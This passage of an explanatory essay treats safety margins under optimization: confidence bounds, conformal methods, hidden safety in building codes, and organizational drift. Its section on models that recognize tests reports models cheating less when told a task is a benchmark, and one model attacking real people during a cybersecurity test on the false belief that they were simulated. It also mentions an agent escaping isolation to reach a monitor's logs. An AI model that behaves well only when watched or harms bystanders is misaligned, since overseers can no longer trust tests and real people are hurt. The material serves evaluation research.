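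*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from Thomas's university, UMass, solves this by doubling the width of the confidence interval when choosing a candidate, which it calls a hack. The candidate then has to reach −1.04 on the first part of the data, and would pass the test about 88 percent of the time if the optimizer hadn't overfitted. Overfitting makes the candidate's true average worse than it looked, which uses up some of the extra width. The wider interval makes the developer more likely to get a model at all, while the separate test provides the safety guarantee.

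Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods for predicting grades from entrance exams overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95 percent confidence. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and needed one to five months of data to find an improvement.

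Splitting the data leaves less of it for choosing and for testing. UMass' example code uses 40 percent for choosing and 60 percent for testing, a division that UMass' *Safety Test* describes as arbitrary. *SNPL* (2025) notes that splitting can make the choice unstable or leave the test too weak, and proposes a method that uses all the data for both purposes.

A developer can also undo the guarantee by reusing the test. If the first candidate fails and the developer keeps testing new ones on the same data, those data become part of the search. If each unacceptable candidate has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent.

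The choice of confidence bound matters most for rare violations. Many Seldonian algorithms use Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the test results is roughly normal. If a developer tests 50 prompts and sees no violations, the measured variation is zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. But 50 clean results only support a violation rate below about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean results with an exact calculation, and about 15,000 with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any values within a known range. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions *quasi-Seldonian*.

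### High-confidence limits for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* combines Safe RLHF with a Seldonian test. During training, the method requires

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the cost limit. K depends on the number of answers in each training step and the number of test prompts. The researchers enlarged its two parts by factors of 4 and 2, which they found to work well in practice. The finished model then has to pass a t-test on prompts that training didn't use.

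In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the method never returned a model that was over the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials is just enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the real failure rate is below the accepted 10 percent. In a second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, the researchers trained one model with each method at each of five cost limits. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. This fits the expectation that a system trained to meet an estimated limit will end up close to it and sometimes over it, but one run per limit is too few to estimate how often that happens.

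GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It judged the high-confidence model's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. It rated the same model's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, so at least in this small comparison, the added caution didn't make the model less helpful.

The method guarantees with high confidence only that the average learned cost is within the limit, not that each answer is safe. The second experiment reserved 4,000 prompts for the test. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, a model needs a measured average only 0.2 below the limit to pass at 90 percent confidence. That margin covers sampling error in the average and shrinks as the developer adds test prompts. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model or rare, very harmful answers.

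The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but the paper acknowledges that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The test result no longer applies if the developer later lets the system search through more answers per prompt.

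## Measuring uncertainty about an AI system's behaviour

Every method for calculating a margin requires an estimate of the error's size. The robot's engineers started with a standard deviation of 10 for their estimate of the true limit. For a learned limit, such as a safety filter, developers usually keep some examples out of training, have people label them, and compare the labels with the model's ratings. This comparison shows how large the model's errors are on similar examples.

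Suppose the robot's engineers collect their examples during ordinary running, when its speed varies around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. Only about one run in 30,000 exceeds 100, so 10,000 logged runs probably include none that fast. Once an optimizer starts increasing the robot's speed, the robot spends nearly all its time at speeds for which the engineers have no measurements.

The main difficulty with measuring uncertainty for a safety margin is that the developer measures errors on one distribution of behaviour, and the optimizer then moves the system to another. The error is therefore least well measured where the system ends up. Measuring again after the move helps, but if the developer uses the new data to correct the model and then optimizes again, the system moves again.

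### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere, so developers can use the disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, even for options that nobody has labeled.

A cautious system can act on the most pessimistic model in the ensemble. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) mentions a method by Coste and colleagues that maximizes the lowest score from several reward models. An answer then gains nothing if only one model scores it too high.

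Disagreement can't reveal errors that all the models share. Suppose five models rate the danger of the robot's movements, and each model's error has a standard deviation of 10. Part of the error is common to all five, with a standard deviation of 8, and the rest is independent, with a standard deviation of 6. The engineers see only the second part. If the planner searches 1,000 equally dangerous movements for the one that looks safest, the results are:

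| Rating the planner uses | Average underestimate of the chosen movement's danger |
|---|---|
| One model | 32 |
| Average of the five | 27 |
| Highest of the five | 22 |

Engineers who treated the models' disagreement as the whole error would expect the five-model average to be off by only about 9. The disagreement also wouldn't make the chosen movement stand out, because with normal errors the models disagree no more about it than about any other movement.

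Using the highest rating helps mainly because it is about 7 units above the average rating. The engineers would do slightly better by adding a fixed margin of 7 units to the average. An ensemble improves on a fixed margin only if its models disagree most where their errors are largest. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made similar mistakes.

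### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, produces a margin without assuming that the model's errors follow any particular distribution. The engineers label n movements that they didn't use in training and record how far the model underestimated the danger of each. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 199 movements and α = 5 percent, the margin is the 190th error.

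The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the 199 old errors and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. If all 200 are ranked from smallest to largest, the new error is equally likely to take any position, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 190th smallest old error.

*Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits an average loss instead. Suppose the loss is 1 when a filter lets a harmful answer through and 0 otherwise. The developer tests different cutoffs on n labeled cases and picks the loosest one for which

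(harmful answers let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next case being a failure. With 999 cases and α = 1 percent, a cutoff qualifies if the filter lets through at most nine harmful answers. With fewer than 99 cases, no cutoff qualifies, even if the filter catches every harmful answer.

A search breaks the exchangeability assumption. Suppose the engineers' margin covers exactly 95 percent of movements, and the planner considers N equally dangerous movements and picks the one rated least dangerous. That movement has the largest underestimate, so the margin covers it only if the margin covers all N. If the errors are independent, the probability that it covers all N is 0.95^N, or about 60 percent for 10 movements and 0.6 percent for 100.

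One fix is to give more weight to labeled examples that resemble what the optimizer picks. This reduces the effective sample size by an amount that depends on the coverage coefficient C, which Wachi and colleagues used to measure how far a system's choices depart from a baseline. If n labeled examples come from the baseline, their effective sample size is only about n/C. At C = 100, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about ten. Weighting can't help with options that the baseline never produces.

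A better fix is to label the options that the search returns. The developer runs the complete search on several hundred tasks and has people check the option chosen for each one. These errors are exchangeable with the error on the next task, as long as the model, search length and mix of tasks stay the same.

Even then, the developer can't simply use conformal risk control to choose a filter's cutoff. The standard method assumes that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss, which can be false when a search follows the filter. A stricter cutoff might reject the safe answer that had the highest reward score, so that the search selects an unsafe one instead.

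### Errors in distance and errors in motion

A robot's planner has to predict where each action will take the robot and how close that position is to a limit. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* tested errors in these two predictions separately. In a simple two-dimensional task, a moving point had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving its workspace. Each version had five runs:

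| What the planner had to work with | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance to disk | Smallest distance to workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances and motion | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Random errors in distances | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Distances learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact distances, 80 percent speed error in motion | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

A negative distance means the point crossed the limit. The errors in distance made the planner overcautious, so it stopped well short of the goal. The random errors probably had this effect because the planner scores a plan by its worst step, so one bad error can make a safe plan look unsafe.

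The error in the motion model made the planner overconfident. It reached the goal but broke limits in three of the five runs. It calculated the distance to the disk exactly for the positions it predicted, but the point ended up elsewhere. Engineers who checked only the distance signal would have found no error. A margin has to cover errors in predicting where the system will go as well as errors in judging whether that place is safe.

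These results come from a toy problem with one size of error for each case, and errors in a safety signal don't always lead to caution. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, such errors let unsafe answers through. The planner in the toy problem could also stay safe by standing still, which isn't always possible. In another experiment in the same study, the point had momentum and started 1.60 from the disk. At a speed of 1.4 it needed 0.82 to stop and stayed clear of the disk. At 3.0 it needed 3.75 and went into the disk, even though its planner had exact information.

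### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on n prompts and sees no harmful answers. As with the 299 clean results needed to support a rate of 1 percent, the highest rate p that the tests can't rule out with 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*.

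After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 750,000 harmful answers a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 750,000. The developer would need 7.5 billion clean tests to show that the expected number is below one a day.

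Tests alone couldn't establish the safety of airliners either. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. By the rule of three, supporting a rate that low would take about 27 million test flights without a death. Safety engineers instead divide the acceptable risk among a system's parts and add redundancy where a part can't meet its target.

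AI developers can also combine safeguards, but how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If two filters each miss one harmful answer in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, about one harmful answer in a million will get past both. If both filters miss the same answers, the second adds nothing. A search for answers that pass both filters will favor the harmful answers that both miss.

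Developers can also extrapolate from near misses. A language model assigns a probability to any answer it might give, so a developer can estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer even if none appears. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

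For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of 10 million prompts has a 1 percent chance. But if each tenfold increase in prompts actually multiplies the highest probability by 15 rather than 10, the chance is 5 percent.

Like the high-confidence tests, the forecast assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It also may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

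### A bound that holds for every action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most worried member puts an action's chance of causing harm below 1 percent, the true chance must be below 1 percent too.

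In practice, some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action, so the method drops the least plausible theories. It ranks theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm under the theory |
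|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.87 percent. With α = 0.05, the method keeps A and B and puts the bound at 2 percent. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps all three and raises the bound to 60 percent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. With at least that probability, the true theory never drops out of the set, so the bound holds for every action at every time. Searching through a million actions therefore doesn't weaken the bound, although it would weaken a conformal margin. But α may have to be very small. If the true theory's prior probability is one in 1,000 and δ is 5 percent, α has to be below 0.00005, which may keep many alarming theories in the set.

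The paper tests this in a simulated game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. A guardrail blocks actions whose estimated chance of harm is too high. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average across theories.

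The researchers also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. With a large α, this happened more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50 percent chance of harm, the estimate was usually too low, and the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would be most wrong about the actions a guardrail most needs to stop, which tend to have the highest rewards in this game.

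The guarantee also requires exact probabilities for the theories, which no one can calculate for a realistic world. A neural network would have to approximate them, and a search could exploit its errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

A successor paper addresses a different part of the problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider whether the risk estimator itself could turn out to be dangerous. They propose training a predictor to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. Their main result is

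chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ K · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and K is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and K is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The paper doesn't measure either value, but argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that K is small because nothing in training rewards harm.

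The result does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes, adversarial queries, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also depends on what the data reveal, so an honest predictor could still miss a hazard that the data don't show. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to an agent that searches for the predictor's honest mistakes, and a safety margin has to cover that case.

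Ebtekar and Cohen make their agent assume that unfamiliar situations could be terrible, which avoids the need to estimate their risk. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent reliably earns 0.9. It will then reject a new scheme that would otherwise earn 1.0 if it believes the chance of receiving −1,000 is more than about one in 10,000. When its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

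Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing won't trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. The agent can still learn to do about as well as its best mentor. The result is purely theoretical, and the idealized agent it describes can't be computed exactly.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these measurements assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which may not be true of a model that recognizes tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on these findings, says that in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

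The possibility of a test came up in 96 percent of runs. That figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether the thought changed what it did. It also comes from a single test, with no matching figure for ordinary use. If the model wondered about tests just as often during real work, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real work.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge model reviewed evidence about Mythos 5.2's internal processing and found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

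Changing only what a model is told can show whether it behaves differently when it expects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This is direct evidence that expecting a test can change behavior, although peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments.

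Believing that a situation is artificial can also make behavior worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

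Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A developer could try to allow for test awareness by measuring its effect and widening the margin. If a model misbehaves five times as often when it doesn't expect a test, which is roughly the ratio for Fable 5.2, the bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 15 in 10,000. More tests would lower the original bound but not the factor of five. That factor comes from one task and one model, and it could be too low because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line.

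## How better models and tighter designs remove unwritten margins

Suppose the warehouse robot's speedometer reads 15 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and the engineers don't know about the bias. When the robot runs at the written limit of 80 on its speedometer, it moves at about 65. The engineers' estimate of the true limit is still 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the robot has about a 0.3 percent chance of exceeding it. The engineers then install a better speedometer, which is right on average and has a standard deviation of 2. The robot now moves at about 80, and the chance rises to 2.5 percent.

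The new speedometer is better in every respect and the written limit hasn't changed, but the robot is eight times as likely to exceed the true limit. The old speedometer's error had provided 15 units of margin that nobody had recorded. Structural engineers call this *hidden safety*, meaning margin that exists only because the models are conservative. Organizations also lose margins through deadlines and habit, but hidden safety can disappear even if everyone follows the rules.

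Engineers who know about the loss can return to the old level of risk by lowering the written limit to 72. The robot still moves faster than 65, because the better speedometer leaves less uncertainty for the margin to cover.

### Wind loads in the Eurocode

Building codes can retain hidden safety margins for decades. Code writers calibrate partial safety factors to match the reliability of older structures, but part of that reliability came from models that overestimated loads or underestimated strengths. The factors may therefore be large enough only while engineers keep using those models.

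Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, estimated the size of this effect for wind. The Eurocode calculates a wind load by multiplying four numbers:

- the wind pressure, which is the same for a whole zone on a national map
- an exposure coefficient for the terrain and the structure's height
- a force coefficient for the structure's shape
- a structural factor, because a gust doesn't hit the whole surface at once and may make the structure sway.

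Engineers can replace these numbers with wind measurements from the site and tests in a wind tunnel. Teichgräber and colleagues assumed that these advanced methods are right on average. They assumed that the true values average 80 percent of the Eurocode's for wind pressure and exposure, 90 percent for the force coefficient and 100 percent for the structural factor. They then compared designs across a range of typical structures:

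| What the advanced methods replace | Required strength | Failure probability | Extra safety factor needed | Required strength with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Force coefficient | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Structural factor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

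(Strengths and failure probabilities are averages, relative to designs that use the Eurocode's own wind model.)

With all four replacements, the average annual failure probability rises from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 8,000, although every structure still satisfies the code. Multiplying the wind load by an extra factor of 1.20 restores the original safety. Even then, the average required strength is only 70 percent of the original, because the better methods add strength where a structure needs it and remove it elsewhere.

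The effect of better information on safety depends on how much hidden safety it removes and how much precision it adds. The Eurocode overestimates wind pressure and exposure by the same proportion, but replacing the pressure value hardly changes the risk, while replacing the exposure coefficient triples it. Measuring pressure on site reduces the standard deviation of its relative error from about 30 percent to 10 percent, which nearly makes up for the lost hidden safety. For exposure, the standard deviation falls only from 15 to 5 percent. The structural factor had no hidden safety, so a more precise value makes structures safer.

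These results depend on error distributions that are partly assumed, and Teichgräber and colleagues warn that the size of the extra factor is sensitive to them. The reduction in required strength also doesn't mean a 30 percent saving in material, because the amount of material in a beam doesn't rise in proportion to its strength, and other requirements, such as limits on how far the beam may bend, can determine its size.

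### Checking a bridge and designing one

A better model is less dangerous if engineers use it only to check something that already exists. Teichgräber and Straub (2022), in *A study on the effects of hidden safety when assessing existing structures*, simulated 10,000 bridges. They estimated that the true traffic load averages about 70 percent of the value in the Eurocode. Designing the bridges with a more accurate traffic model raised their average annual failure probability from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 3 million. (The absolute figures are unrealistically low because the study leaves out other loads and several sources of error.)

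Teichgräber and Straub then considered bridges designed with the old model that now carry 30 percent more traffic. The average failure probability rises to about 1 in 90,000. An engineer uses the better model to estimate the new load on each bridge, and accepts the bridge if this estimate is no higher than the load in its original design. About 69 percent of the bridges pass, and their average failure probability is 1 in 59 million, lower than the original average for all the bridges.

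The better model doesn't remove any steel from the accepted bridges, so many of them keep part of their hidden safety margin. In a new design, the engineer would use the lower load estimate to remove steel until the bridge only just met the code.

The same difference could matter for a chatbot's safety filter. Suppose a filter overrates the danger of most medical questions, and the developer replaces it with a more accurate one but keeps the same cutoff. A chatbot trained with the old filter will at first keep giving cautious answers, which the new filter accepts. If the developer then trains the chatbot against the new filter, it can learn to give answers the old filter would have blocked. Most will be useful, but some may be dangerous answers that the old filter blocked only because it was overcautious. To keep the same safety level, the developer would have to compare how much harm gets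 through before and after retraining, and tighten the cutoff if necessary.

### When two kinds of failure coincide

Optimization can also remove a margin that exists because a structure is stronger against one kind of failure than another. A thin metal panel with ribs can buckle by bowing as a whole or by wrinkling between the ribs. Suppose it would wrinkle at 80 tonnes and bow at 120. A designer might move metal from the ribs to the sheet between them until the calculated load for both is 100 tonnes, which makes the panel look 25 percent stronger without adding weight.

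But wrinkles make the panel less stiff, so it bows more easily. Bowing puts extra pressure on one side, which then wrinkles sooner. A real panel has small dents and bends that start both processes early, so it can fail well below 100 tonnes.

*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) cites books by Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt for the general finding that optimizing structures that can buckle may make them extremely sensitive to imperfections. If a structure's two buckling loads are far apart, it can remain stable after it starts to buckle. As the loads get closer, it becomes highly unstable once buckling begins.

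Kouhia and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simpler example, a column that can be crushed or can buckle in one way. They model it as a rigid bar of length L with a square cross-section of side b, standing on a spring that resists tilting. The designer chooses the thickness and the steel so that the calculated crushing and buckling loads both equal the load the column has to carry. If the column starts with a tilt of θ₀ and has tilted to an angle θ under load, the share of the design load it can support is

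tanh(α(θ − θ₀)) / (α sin θ), where α = 4L/b

The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off, much as the column's resistance to bending levels off when the steel yields. The column's capacity is the highest value this formula reaches as θ increases:

| Initial tilt | Capacity at L/b = 10 | Capacity at L/b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 radian | 97% | 95% |
| 0.001 radian | 86% | 80% |

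A tilt of 0.001 radian is only one millimeter per meter of height, but it costs the thicker column 14 percent of its capacity and the more slender one 20 percent. For small tilts, the loss is roughly (1.5αθ₀)^(2/3). Because the exponent is less than one, even very small tilts matter. Making the column ten times straighter removes only about three-quarters of the loss. (A simplified sensitivity formula in the paper drops a cube root and gives impossibly large losses, but the load formula above doesn't have this problem.)

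The losses are larger in a fuller model, which accounts for compressed steel having less strength left to resist bending. In this model, even a perfectly upright column supports only 62 percent of the design load. With a tilt of 0.001 radian, the thicker column supports 58 percent and the more slender one 55 percent. Most of the shortfall now comes from the interaction between crushing and buckling, which the designer ignored by checking them separately.

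The weaker design doesn't save money in this example. Kouhia and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to the steel's strength times the column's volume, so a column with twice the cross-section and half the steel strength costs the same. Making this change to the column with L/b = 10 quadruples its calculated buckling load and leaves its crushing load unchanged. In the fuller model, the new column supports 85 percent of the design load, while the original supports 58 percent with the same tilt. A designer who checks only cost and the two separate limits would miss this advantage.

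Kouhia and colleagues solve the problem by requiring the *imperfect* column to support the design load and by scoring designs on sensitivity to imperfections as well as cost. The optimized design then uses the weakest steel allowed, which makes the column thicker.

### Inability as a margin

The clearest unwritten margin of an AI system is its inability to do certain kinds of harm. Developers don't choose the size of this margin, and they reduce it whenever they make the system more capable, because many of the skills that make the system useful would also help it cause harm.

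Outside reviewers have relied on this margin when judging Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its conclusions partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. METR (May 2026) later reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had surveyed people who used the model and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

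In its next report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

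If risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, it can rise sharply as they improve, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a catastrophic act during some period, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to carry it out, and a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall chance is 1 in 10 million. If a later model has a 1 in 2 chance of being able to carry it out, the overall chance becomes 1 in 20,000, or 500 times as high. To restore the old risk, the developer would have to make attempts rarer, strengthen the safeguards, or both, by a combined factor of 500.

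In practice, the three probabilities may change together. A more capable model may be better at getting past safeguards, which would make the increase larger. It may also be less inclined to break rules, as GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker suggests.

The developer could learn very little about the second model from a clean record with the first, because the first model's lack of ability would have prevented nearly all the harm whether or not the safeguards worked. A safeguard can also be missing without the developer knowing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to reduce chemical and biological risks. During that time, the company depended on its other protections more than it realized.

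### Where the comparison breaks down

With both inability and hidden safety, people can credit a system's good record to the written safeguards when something else was responsible. But hidden safety comes from an error in the engineers' model, while inability is a property of the AI system itself. Further training reduces the margin from inability, but a more accurate test of the system's abilities doesn't, unless the developer loosens other safeguards in response.

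A model's inability to do something is sometimes a written margin too. The first claim in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without people noticing. The company has recorded that it relies on this margin, but the margin's size can still change.

A developer also can't restore the margin with an extra factor of 1.20. Teichgräber and colleagues could calculate that factor because wind load and strength are measurable, and because they had a basis for estimating the old model's errors. A developer has no comparable measure of how far a model is from being able to cause a catastrophe.

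The column is an even looser analogy. AI safeguards might interact as crushing and buckling do. For example, an agent that escapes its isolated environment might also gain access to the logs that a monitor checks. A developer who tested the isolation and the monitor separately would then overestimate their combined protection. But the developer couldn't use the column's formula to calculate the size of the error, because the formula comes from the mechanics of steel.

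Tests of AI capability are also becoming less informative as the margin shrinks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR couldn't set an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tests. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of general trends and information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated and could no longer measure further progress well, according to ai.rud.is. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

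That makes it harder to know when to strengthen other safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic had less time to prepare than its own assessment implied.

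## How organizations set margins and use them up

An organization with a safety margin always has reasons to use some of it. A trucking company makes fewer trips by loading its trucks closer to a bridge's weight limit, and an AI company can release a model sooner if it shortens the safety tests. If enough people look for cheaper or easier ways to do their own jobs, the organization behaves like an optimizer and moves toward its limits, even if nobody decides to take more risk.

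### Drift toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures all the ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes out of business, the staff are overloaded, or the work is unsafe. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary. People also vary their methods from day to day, and so have many chances to discover which ones save money or effort.

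Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue. Rasmussen also doubts that a wider margin will last, because people adapt to it. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

Backup safeguards can hide the drift. Suppose the staff of a plant make 1,000 dangerous errors a year, and three independent checks each miss one error in 100. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If the staff stop doing one check, an accident happens about once in ten years. A manager who stays for five years has a 61 percent chance of seeing no accident, and may conclude that the check was a waste of time. If the staff then drop another check, the plant has ten accidents a year.

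In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about ship design, harbor design, cargo, passengers, schedules and the crew's working patterns. The people who made these decisions were each trying to save time or money in their own department, and couldn't see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used up. Rasmussen argues that in such cases, preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until someone made another mistake.

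Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it. That may be safer than a very large margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure. Rasmussen adds in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that competition forces managers to keep optimizing, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

Much of the evidence for this model comes from accident investigations, which leave out organizations that stayed well away from the boundary. Rasmussen also gives no way to measure the pressures, so the model can explain why a margin shrinks but can't predict how fast.

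### Bridges that had always worked

A whole profession can use up a margin over decades. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, describes the bridge failures in which they saw a pattern:

| Bridge | Year | Type | Main technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Iron girders with ties | Sideways buckling of the beams |
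| Tay, Britain | 1879 | Truss | Wind load |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | Suspension | Movement caused by wind |
| Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of imperfect plates |

These bridges were all of accepted types, and Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had made them as strong as accepted methods required. But as engineers built larger bridges, a factor that had hardly mattered in earlier ones became decisive.

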